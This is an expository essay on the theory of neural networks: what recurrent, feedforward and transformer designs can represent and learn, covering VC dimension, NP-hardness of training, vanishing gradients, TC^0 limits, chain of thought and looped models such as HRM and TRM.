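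Less regular functions need many more steps. Across all functions on this interval whose values and slopes stay between −1 and 1, the worst-case error of a recurrent network with a fixed number of units and fixed weight size can't shrink faster than in proportion to $1/t$, so cutting the error tenfold takes at least about ten times as many steps. A three-layer network built from bumps needs about ten times as many units for the same improvement. For functions of this kind in general, a recurrent network therefore replaces units with steps at close to an even rate. The huge savings for the sawtooth and $x^2$ depend on the special structure of those functions.

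### What a count of units leaves out

A three-layer network can update all its hidden units at the same time. With room for a million units and one millisecond per update, it needs one millisecond of hidden updates to produce the 20-fold sawtooth, while the two-unit recurrent network needs 20 milliseconds. On a machine that updates one unit at a time, the recurrent network needs 40 updates and the three-layer network more than a million. The recurrent design is clearly better for the devices Hutter and colleagues have in mind, which have little memory and plenty of time. An animal that has to react quickly has less time, but its brain also has limited space and energy.

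The recurrent constructions for $x^2$, for polynomials and for continuous functions take a single number as input, except in the step that multiplies two numbers. Hutter and colleagues expect their results for polynomials to extend to several inputs fairly easily. Such an extension wouldn't remove the curse of dimensionality for functions in general, and nobody knows how much of what a brain computes has the kind of structure that makes small networks possible. We therefore can't use these theorems to calculate how large a three-layer network would have to be to replace a brain.

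People also constructed all these recurrent networks by hand from a complete description of the target. The weights for $x^2$ come from a formula for $x^2$, and the 5,320-unit network contains a list of polynomials already fitted to the function. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that Telgarsky's theorem likewise doesn't establish that training would find the compact deep network.

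## Why a network that can represent a function may fail to learn it

Unlike the people who designed the networks in the previous section, a system that learns has only examples to work from, so its final error has three parts. If $R(g)$ is the average error of a network $g$ on new inputs, then

$$R(\hat g)-R(g^*)=\underbrace{R(\hat g)-R(g_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{R(g_n)-R(g_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(g_F)-R(g^*)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

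Here $g^*$ is the best possible rule, $g_F$ is the best network in the family, $g_n$ is the network in the family that best fits the $n$ examples, and $\hat g$ is the network that training produces. Suppose the family consists of networks of a given size. If $g^*$ makes no mistakes, $g_F$ is wrong 3% of the time, $g_n$ 5% and $\hat g$ 9%, then the approximation error is 3 percentage points, the estimation error 2 and the optimisation error 4.

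The universal approximation theorem guarantees only that a large enough network can make the approximation error small. Enlarging the network can increase the estimation error, because a larger family of networks contains more that fit the training examples but are wrong elsewhere. In the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, Sutherland (2025) points out that some network can approximate how a very smart person would respond to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, but the theorem doesn't ensure that learning from examples would find it.

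### How many examples are enough

The number of examples needed to learn a smooth function can grow as quickly with the number of inputs as the number of units did. Jiao and colleagues study a recurrent network that reads $N$ numbers and predicts one, and they assume that training finds the best fit to $n$ examples. If the target function has bounded slopes, the average squared error shrinks like $n^{-2/(N+2)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about a million times as many examples when the network reads ten numbers, and about $10^{51}$ times as many when it reads a hundred. No method can guarantee a better rate for all functions of this kind, so switching to a feedforward network wouldn't improve this guarantee.

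Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is computer scientists' standard definition of what can be learned from a reasonable number of examples. A class of yes-or-no classifiers is PAC-learnable if, for every error tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ and every risk of failure $\delta > 0$, there are a number $m$ and a learning procedure that, given $m$ random examples, returns with probability at least $1-\delta$ a classifier whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The same $m$ must be enough for every target and every distribution of inputs.

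Whether a class is PAC-learnable depends on its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some classifier in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. A single threshold unit with two inputs has VC dimension 3. Its straight-line boundary can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but any four points have some labelling that no straight line can produce, such as exclusive or on the corners of a square.

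A class of binary classifiers is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. To see why an infinite VC dimension rules out learning, suppose that 1,000 examples were enough. The class shatters some set of 2,000 points, which means it contains a classifier for every possible labeling of them. Suppose every input is one of these points, all equally likely, and their labels are chosen by coin toss. The 1,000 examples cover at most half of the points and give no information about the labels of the rest. Any learning procedure therefore gets half of the rest wrong on average, so its average error is at least a quarter, even though some classifier in the class labels all 2,000 points correctly. The same argument works for any other number of examples, using twice as many points.

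Every universal class has an infinite VC dimension. As Sutherland shows, for any finite set of points and any labels, some continuous function is well above zero at the points labelled 1 and well below zero at the points labelled 0. A universal class contains a close approximation to that function, which gives the same labels. So no universal class is PAC-learnable, including the class of all three-layer networks of any width.

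Limiting the network's size usually solves this problem, but a ReLU or sigmoid network of limited size is no longer universal. Limiting the number of weights isn't always enough, because Ismailov's special activation function lets a single hidden unit approximate every continuous function of one input, which gives that unit an infinite VC dimension. Sutherland describes a compromise in which the permitted size grows with the number of examples. This can eventually learn any target, but the number of examples needed depends on the target, and nobody can state it in advance.

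### Longer inputs and the VC dimension

In a recurrent network the VC dimension also depends on the length of the input, as Koiran and Sontag, in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove. Their results for $w$ weights and inputs of length $k$, where $k$ is much larger than $w$, are roughly as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Activation function | Feedforward network | Recurrent network |
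|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $w\log w$ | Between $w\log(k/w)$ and $w^2+w\log(wk)$ |
| Made of polynomial pieces, such as ReLU | $w^2$ | Between $wk$ and $w^2k$ |

For the sigmoid, the recurrent figure lies between $wk$ and $w^4k^2$.

Their proof for threshold units shows how a longer input can raise the VC dimension without any new weights. Take these three strings of eight bits:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
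|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First string | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second string | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third string | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a network reads an eight-bit string and outputs the bit at one position, which is set by a single adjustable number. Three strings can be chosen so that the eight positions give all eight possible labellings, which means the network shatters them. Position 5, for example, labels them 1, 0 and 1. With 16-bit strings the network can shatter four, and with 1,024-bit strings it can shatter ten.

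Koiran and Sontag found lower bounds on the VC dimension of recurrent networks that are not very different from the upper bound given by unrolling the network. This surprised them because the upper bound doesn't account for every layer having the same weights, so they had expected it to be far too high. If inputs can have any length, the VC dimension of a recurrent design with a fixed number of weights can therefore be infinite, in which case no number of examples is enough for every distribution of inputs.

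A feedforward network needs more weights for every additional input, so its VC dimension usually grows with the length of the input, as a recurrent network's does. Because of this growth, a recurrent network's small number of weights, which looked like an advantage in the previous section, doesn't guarantee that it can learn from a small number of examples.

### Finding the best weights

Even with plenty of examples, finding the weights that fit them best can be extremely hard. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that for a network of only three threshold units, two hidden and one output, it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of weights gives the right output for every example in a list. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A method is fast if its number of steps grows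 no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The size grows with the number of inputs and examples, while the network keeps its three units.

Sutherland cites a later proof by Surbhi Goel and colleagues (2021) that minimising the squared error of even a single ReLU unit is NP-hard. If some unit fits every example exactly, standard methods can find it quickly, because each positive output gives an equation for the weighted sum and each output of zero requires the sum to be at most zero. The difficulty arises when no exact fit exists. The training method then has to choose which examples should give an output of zero, and the number of possible choices can be enormous.

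Both results show that no fast method exists if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. To reach the stronger conclusion that a problem takes exponential time, many researchers have relied on the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It states that every method for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$.

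The exponential time hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for 3-SAT whose running time grows roughly like $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which is eventually far below $2^{cn}$ for every constant $c > 0$. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that results derived from the hypothesis could still be true but now need another proof. Goel and colleagues, for example, used a stronger version of the hypothesis to derive some of their lower bounds on training time, so those bounds are now unsupported.

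The NP-hardness results of Blum and Rivest and of Goel and colleagues still hold, because they do not depend on the hypothesis. The new method's running time still grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, and P versus NP remains open. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for some other well-known NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

NP-hardness applies to every training method, including whatever a brain does, if the method has to find the best fit for every possible set of examples. It doesn't rule out a method that works on most of the examples that occur in practice.

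### When gradients carry no signal

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The gradient lists how quickly the error changes with each weight. If the gradient hardly depends on the target function, it can't guide the network towards that function.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah showed that a network can fail to learn a function it can represent. They chose a random subset of the $d$ input bits and labelled each input by whether that subset contained an odd or even number of 1s. They then trained a three-layer ReLU network with $10d$ hidden units, more than enough to represent the parity of any subset. Learning became harder as $d$ increased, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

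Their explanation is easiest to follow for squared error. Let $p$ be the network's output and $h$ the correct label, written as 1 or −1. With half the squared error as the quantity to reduce, its gradient with respect to a weight $w$ is

$$\mathbb E\Big[(p-h)\frac{\partial p}{\partial w}\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[p\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial w}\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[h\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial w}\Big]$$

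where $\mathbb E$ is the average over all inputs. Only the last term depends on the hidden subset, and it measures how well $\partial p/\partial w$ correlates with the labels. There are $2^d$ possible subsets. The labels for any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, like directions at right angles to each other. The squares of an arrow's coordinates add up to its squared length, and in the same way the squared correlations with all $2^d$ sets of labels add up to the average of $(\partial p/\partial w)^2$. On average, each subset's share is only $1/2^d$ of the total.

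For 30 bits, this share is about one billionth. A gradient estimated from a batch of $n$ examples has random errors whose squared size is roughly $1/n$ of the same total, so each step would need about a billion examples for the signal to be as large as the noise. The calculation holds for any network, so adding layers, units or a loop would not make the gradient more informative.

The network can represent the right function, and 40 random examples are enough to identify the subset with a probability above 99.9%, so neither approximation nor estimation is the problem. Each example is an equation for the subset in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a computer can solve 40 such equations almost instantly. Gradient descent fails because it uses the examples differently.

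*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) argues that weak gradients alone do not prove that gradient descent must fail. A method designed for the purpose could reconstruct the subset from gradients on individual examples, and the paper predicts that ordinary gradient descent could learn hidden parities with carefully chosen starting weights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on a proof that allows for a tiny arbitrary error in each gradient, which is enough to erase the information about the subset.

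Choosing the subset at random is also essential. If the task is always the parity of all the bits, a designer can build a network for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable LSTM can solve that version.

Feedback on intermediate steps can also help. In another of their experiments, each example was a set of $k$ small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. One network scored each image and a second combined the scores. Training was much slower when both networks learned only from the final answer than when the first network was also trained on the slope in each image. With enough images, training on the final answer alone made no progress. The researchers gave that version 20,000 training steps and the version with feedback on the slopes only 2,500.

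### Learning across long delays

Gradients in recurrent networks can also vanish or explode over many steps, a problem that Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed in 1994. In a single unit with no activation function and state $h[t]=a\,h[t-1]+x[t]$, a change to the input at one step changes the state 100 steps later by $a^{100}$ times as much. This factor is about 0.00003 for $a=0.9$ and about 14,000 for $a=1.1$. The gradient contains the same factor, so it vanishes in the first case and explodes in the second. An activation function also multiplies the gradient by its slope at every step. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 1/4, so vanishing is more common.

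Careful tuning of $a$ does not fully solve this. Bengio and colleagues showed that a network can store a bit reliably despite noise only if small disturbances to its state shrink. Old inputs then have less and less effect on the current state, and the gradient with respect to them shrinks exponentially. LSTMs, introduced in 1997, carry information forward along a more direct path, which reduces this problem.

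*On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Li, E and colleagues, 2020) analyzes continuous-time recurrent networks without activation functions. The target's output is a weighted sum of all past inputs, where $\rho(s)$ is the weight on the input from $s$ units of time ago. The hidden units can produce only combinations of exponentially fading weights. If $\rho(s)$ fades more slowly, like $1/s^{1+\omega}$, the paper's construction needs about $\omega\,\varepsilon^{-1/\omega}$ hidden units for an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring a constant factor. For an error of 0.01, that is 100 units when $\omega=1$, 5,000 when $\omega=0.5$ and 25 million when $\omega=0.25$.

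Li and colleagues did not rule out a construction that needs fewer units. But Jiang and colleagues report a partial converse. Under some technical conditions, these networks can closely approximate a target and its rates of change only if the target's memory fades exponentially.

Longer delays also slow training. Suppose the target depends partly on recent inputs and partly on inputs from around a time $D$ earlier, and the network has already learned the recent part. Its error is still large, but the gradient contains the factor $t\exp(-wt)$, where $w$ is how quickly a hidden unit forgets and $t$ is close to $D$. For $w=0.1$, this factor is about 0.005 at a delay of 100 and 0.0000004 at a delay of 200. The error therefore stays almost constant for a long time. Li and colleagues prove that this period grows at least like $\exp(cD)/D^2$ for some positive constant $c$.

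The proof assumes that the inputs are random and uncorrelated, and that each unit feeds back only to itself. However, the researchers also saw such plateaus when they used a popular improved version of gradient descent to train recurrent networks with activation functions.

When the delay is long, a feedforward network can learn better than a recurrent one. If its window is long enough, it receives the old input directly and has a separate weight for it, so no loop shrinks that part of the gradient. Jiang and colleagues describe a slowly fading target that recurrent networks approximate less effectively than certain feedforward networks, whose layers combine inputs at increasingly long intervals.

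### Which rule a network picks up

A finite set of examples never determines the rule on its own. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue in infinitely many ways, and someone who answers 10 relies on a preference for simple patterns. Such a preference in a network and its training method is called inductive bias. It comes from the network's design, its starting weights and how training changes them.

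In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested whether networks learn rules that continue to work on longer inputs. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with strings of 1 to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The models included simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers (the design behind most current language models), and recurrent networks with either a stack or a tape as extra memory. A stack gives access only to the item added last, while a tape lets the network move between items.

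Their score is the average accuracy on the longer strings, from the best run across ten random starts and several training settings. They counted 90% or more as success. Guessing gives 50% on most tasks, but 20% on sorting.

| Task | Simple recurrent | With a stack | With a tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reversing a string | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
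| Repeating a string | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
| Sorting | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

Many of the networks that failed were large enough to fit the training strings perfectly, and more data and training time did not help them. The networks that succeeded on a task mostly had the kind of memory it requires. Parity needs only a fixed number of internal states, reversing a string needs a stack, and repeating one needs more flexible access to memory. Sorting a few kinds of symbol needs only counting, which LSTMs do well.

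The internal workings of some of the successful networks confirmed that they had learned a general method. The network with a stack reversed a string by adding each symbol to the stack until the input ended, then removing them one by one. The hidden states of the simple network that computed parity formed four clusters, although two would have been enough.

With unlimited precision, a simple recurrent network could act as a Turing machine and reverse strings of any length, but the ones Delétang and colleagues trained scored 62%. Limited precision is part of the reason, although 16 units with 32-bit numbers have enough possible states to store 500 bits. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be suitable weights that their training did not find.

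An ordinary three-layer network would need 500 inputs for this test, and inputs 41 to 500 would be unused and set to zero throughout training. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights on those inputs would receive no gradient and would keep their random starting values. Most bits of a 500-bit string would therefore pass through untrained weights. The recurrent network applies the weights it learned on short strings to every later symbol, so its design favours rules that work at any length.

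This bias is useful only when the same rule applies at every step. Delétang and colleagues note that a stronger bias generally makes a network less universal. A network that succeeded in their tests at 500 symbols might still fail at 5,000, and some successful networks already became slightly less accurate as strings got longer. They also took the best result from ten starts, which shows what a design can learn, but typical runs may have done worse.

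### Why large networks often learn anyway

Any explanation of why networks fail to learn must account for the fact that very large ones often learn difficult tasks. In a 2022 article, Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic and was far from being able to check the proofs in a research paper. In November 2026, he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI finding such proofs itself within five years.

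The PAC result covers every possible target and every distribution of inputs, so a particular problem may need fewer examples than it implies. Its proof chooses labels by tossing coins, which no learner could predict. The labels people care about usually have some pattern, and similar inputs often have similar labels. The VC dimension is also a crude guide to how many examples a large network needs. Sutherland mentions bounds on the estimation error that depend on the size of the weights and not directly on their number, so a network with millions of small weights may need fewer examples than its number of weights suggests.

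The NP-hardness results concern the best fit with a tiny network, and a larger one can make fitting much easier. With as many sigmoid hidden units as examples, we can usually set the hidden weights at random and find the output weights by solving a system of linear equations. This works even for random labels, so it doesn't explain why the network would be right about new inputs. Li and colleagues cite a proof that training also succeeds for large enough recurrent networks, but they doubt that it covers the cases that arise in practice. Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true even if neural networks work well on all the problems we care about.

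Hidden parity is also unusually hard to learn, because a guess at the subset that is wrong about a single bit predicts the output no better on average than random guessing. The network therefore has no way to improve gradually. A network learning to recognise faces, by contrast, does somewhat better than chance once it can detect eyes, and it can build on that.

These replies explain why the worst cases may be rare, but they do not predict which network will learn which task. Fortnow remarks that "we have no real idea" why neural networks are so powerful. Their practical success also doesn't show that design is unimportant, because people found the successful designs partly by trying many others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compared designs with the same expressive power on a simple task, encoding a curve made of straight pieces. Gradient descent took far longer with some designs than with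 others, and making the network wider or deeper did not help much.

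## Whether current AI systems are feedforward or recurrent

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) calls the transformer the workhorse of modern AI. It is neither a three-layer network nor a classical recurrent one. It computes each new word or part of a word in one feedforward pass, and that output becomes part of its next input, so the process as a whole contains a loop although no single pass does.

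### One pass through a transformer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. As *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) sets out, a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, adds numbers that mark its position, and sends all the lists through a fixed series of blocks. Each block has two parts. The first is attention, which lets each position collect information from the positions before it:

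$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

The block computes $q_i$ from the list at position $i$, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ from the list at position $j$. The product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is a score for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, two tokens with scores of 3 and 0 get weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The second part of the block is usually a three-layer network that acts on each position separately, with the same weights at every position. After the last block, the list at the final position determines the next token.

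In a transformer, information moves only from one block to the next and from earlier positions to later ones, so there are no loops. The number of blocks doesn't depend on the length of the input. A longer input therefore makes a transformer wider, whereas it makes an unrolled recurrent network deeper.

### Feeding the output back

To write more than one token, the model adds each new token to the text and runs again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define the text after $k$ steps, for an input $x$, as

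$$f^{0}(x)=x,\qquad f^{k+1}(x)=f^k(x)\cdot f(f^k(x))$$

where $f$ is one pass through the transformer and the dot means "followed by". They describe the tokens written on the way to an answer as "a kind of recurrent state". Asked whether 1011 has an odd number of 1s, a model could write 1, 1, 0, 1, which are the running answers of the two-unit recurrent network from the first section.

Unlike the hidden state of a classical recurrent network, this state grows at every step, and the model never overwrites it. Each step also passes on little information, at most 17 bits if the model chooses among 100,000 possible tokens, although the lists inside the model hold thousands of numbers. Models store some of these numbers to save work, but the tokens already determine them. In this respect a transformer resembles the networks of Siegelmann, Horne and Giles in which only the output feeds back.

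Unrolling the whole process still gives a feedforward network. A model with 60 blocks that writes 10,000 tokens becomes a network 600,000 blocks deep.

### The limit on a single pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass can solve only problems in the class $\mathrm{TC}^0$. A problem is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if circuits of threshold gates can solve it for inputs of every length $n$ with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number, so such a circuit is much like a feedforward network of threshold units. Parity is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ because one hidden layer with a unit for each bit is enough.

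The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have at most a constant times $\log n$ bits, which is enough to record a position in the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

Transformers are also universal approximators, as *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) notes alongside the $\mathrm{TC}^0$ limit. The two results are compatible because a universal approximation theorem allows a network of any size for each target, while the $\mathrm{TC}^0$ limit concerns one transformer that must handle increasingly long inputs.

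The simplest task that a single transformer pass probably can't do is to follow a shell game. Five cups stand in a row, someone reads out a long list of swaps, and the task is to report the final order. There are only 120 possible orders, so a recurrent network with a fixed number of threshold units can do this for a list of any length. If a single transformer pass could too, $\mathrm{TC}^0$ would equal $\mathrm{NC}^1$, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a number of layers that grows like $\log n$. Most researchers think $\mathrm{NC}^1$ is larger, but nobody has proved it.

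Other tasks need other assumptions:

| Task that a single pass cannot do for every input length | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Following five cups through a list of swaps | $\mathrm{TC}^0\ne\mathrm{NC}^1$ |
| Deciding whether one-way links lead from one point to another | $\mathrm{TC}^0\ne\mathrm{NL}$ |
| Working out the output of a logic circuit described in the input | $\mathrm{TC}^0\ne\mathrm{P}$ |
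| Deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula | $\mathrm{TC}^0\ne\mathrm{NP}$ |
| Computing the permanent of a table of numbers | Nothing unproved |

NL is the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it always guesses correctly. Each class from $\mathrm{NC}^1$ to NP contains the ones before it, so the first assumption implies the other three.

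You get the permanent of a table by choosing one number from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplying the chosen numbers, and adding up the results for every possible choice. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, it is $ad+bc$. In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal needed an unproven assumption to show that transformers cannot compute the permanent, although they cited Eric Allender's proof that it lies outside a slightly stricter version of $\mathrm{TC}^0$. According to Altabaa and colleagues, the most recent results place transformers inside that stricter version. Combined with Allender's proof, these results remove the need for the assumption.

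The first assumption was still open in November 2026, when *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) relied on it, even though AI systems had settled many old questions in complexity theory that year. That month Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not separate P from NP, because circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary ones. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. Such a proof would establish the fourth assumption in the table, since $\mathrm{TC}^0$ lies inside P, but it would leave the first open.

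The limit also applies only to long enough inputs, which for the cups may mean a very large number of swaps. We can combine the swaps in pairs, each pair giving a single rearrangement, and then keep combining the rearrangements in pairs until one is left. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer that repeats some of its layers can follow any machine with a fixed number of states, and that the depth it needs grows only like the logarithm of the input length. If each round took four layers, 60 layers would be enough for about 33,000 swaps. So when a large model loses track of the cups after a hundred swaps, the $\mathrm{TC}^0$ result is probably not the reason.

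### What written steps add

The 2022 proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. In the 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a model gains by writing intermediate tokens, often called a chain of thought, before it answers:

| Tokens written before answering an input of $n$ tokens | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | At most those that need memory of about $\log n$ bits |
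| About $n$ | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and some more |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For the cups, the model writes the current order after each swap, and a single pass can compute each step. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete task for which the second row helps. The last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and a small change in how the transformer rescales its numbers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also proves that about $n$ written steps are enough to track the cups. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, likewise reports that nearly all known results keep transformers inside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ unless the transformers write intermediate steps.

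*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* also cites experiments in which models improved even when given examples with incorrect reasoning. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from writing out steps, regardless of their content.

Written steps are slow because each one must wait for the one before. A million swaps take about a million written steps, but only 20 rounds of repeated layers. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably be impractical. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that adding recurrent layers can reduce the number of written steps, though the hybrid model in the proof uses a different form of attention from the standard transformers it is compared with.

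The success of language models is therefore weak evidence that intelligence doesn't require loops. A model that writes a long proof goes through the token loop many thousands of times. A model that did equally well when it had to give its whole answer in one pass would better support the argument about brains.

### Recurrent layers at equal size

Some recent models do have recurrent layers. A common type is Gated DeltaNet, whose state is a table $S$ with this update rule:

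$$S_t=\alpha_t\,(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_tv_t^{\top}$$

Here $I$ is the table that leaves everything unchanged, $\alpha_t$ is the share of the old state to keep, and $\beta_t$ is the strength of the update. The layer computes $k_t$, $v_t$ and both strengths from the current input. Suppose that $\alpha_t=1$ and that the two rows of $S$ hold the values of two variables. With $k=(1,0)$ and $\beta=1$, the layer erases the first row and writes $v$ there. With $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, $\beta=2$ and $v=0$, it does this:

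$$I-2kk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

so the two rows change places. If $\beta$ cannot exceed 1, the same $k$ can at most replace both rows with their average. A single number thus decides whether the layer can swap two variables in one step. The update has no activation function, so training can combine steps in pairs, as with the cups, instead of going through them one at a time. Classical recurrent networks don't allow this, which makes them slow to train on long texts.

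*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* tests how well different designs keep track of variables. Its easier problems set variables once or overwrite them with new values. Harder ones add to a variable's current value, and the hardest swap variables. The researchers trained transformers, Gated DeltaNets and hybrids of the two, each with 275 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), on problems with 8 to 256 assignments. They tested the trained models on problems with up to 64,000 assignments.

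| Design | Overwriting, longer than in training | Swapping, lengths used in training | Swapping, longer than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Gets worse, either at once or after about 10 times the length | Not fully learned | Not learned |
| Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 1 | Perfect | Perfect | Gets worse at once |
| Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 2 | Perfect | Perfect | Works up to about 10 times the length |

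The hybrids behaved much like their recurrent parts. At equal size, then, recurrence made a clear difference, and so did the range of $\beta$.

It is less clear why the transformers failed. In the pairing scheme, 256 swaps need only eight rounds, so depth may not have been the obstacle. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of transformers' abilities with experimental results, and found that predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success. But a theory could predict a result correctly and still explain it wrongly. Small transformers could not fit even their training examples of parity. Since parity is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, this failure points to a problem with training.

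The advantage of the recurrent designs largely disappeared in models trained on ordinary text. The researchers tested two models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo-3 and a hybrid version trained on the same text. Both got about 90% of the overwriting problems right but did no better than chance on swaps at every length. The hybrid's recurrent layers can represent a swap exactly, but it evidently hadn't learned to use them that way from predicting ordinary text.

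Four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well on the easier problems. On problems that added to variables or swapped them, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A transformer that wrote down every variable after each assignment could in theory solve these problems, so the scores don't establish a limit on what transformers can represent. The weakness could still matter in practice, because many outputs in a set of real Python functions were about as sensitive to changes in intermediate values as the outputs of the swapping problems.

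### Loops inside the transformer

Another way to add recurrence is to run some of a transformer's blocks several times before it produces a token. The loop then carries whole lists of numbers instead of one token. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained such a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It has two blocks at the start, four in the middle that repeat, and two at the end, so with 32 repetitions a signal passes through 132 blocks. After 180 billion tokens of training, the model solved about 10% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 2% for a version without repetition that had the same number of parameters. The looped version also did many times more computation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loop from that of the extra computation.

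Much smaller looped networks attracted attention in 2025 for their scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* of Wang and colleagues (2025) has 27 million parameters and two brain-inspired recurrent modules, one fast and one slow. It also feeds its whole answer back to improve it further. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 40.3% on the first version of the puzzles.

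HRM scored 32% when ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, tried it on puzzles withheld from the public. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize's analysis, found that an ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's performance. Feeding the answer back once added 13 points, and the feedback helped mostly during training. Much of the score came from learning the particular test puzzles, since a model trained only on the examples that came with them, and on altered copies of those examples, still scored 31% on the public puzzles, against 41% with the full training set.

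*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two-module design with the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. It scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the harder second version. On very difficult Sudoku puzzles it scored 87%, against 55% for the larger model. A four-layer version with about half as many repetitions, and so roughly the same amount of computation, scored only about 80%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the lower score to overfitting, because the network has more weights but only about a thousand puzzles to learn from.

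### Equal parameters or equal computation

A looped model has few parameters for the amount of computation it does, so a fair comparison has to specify whether the models have equal parameters or equal computation. A model that runs 4 blocks 8 times has as many parameters as a 4-block model but does as much computation as a 32-block one. The loop makes it deeper than 4 blocks that run once, but 32 separate blocks can express everything it can, because it can be unrolled into them. If the looped model does better than the 32 separate blocks, it must be because it learns better, as it did with the Sudoku puzzles.

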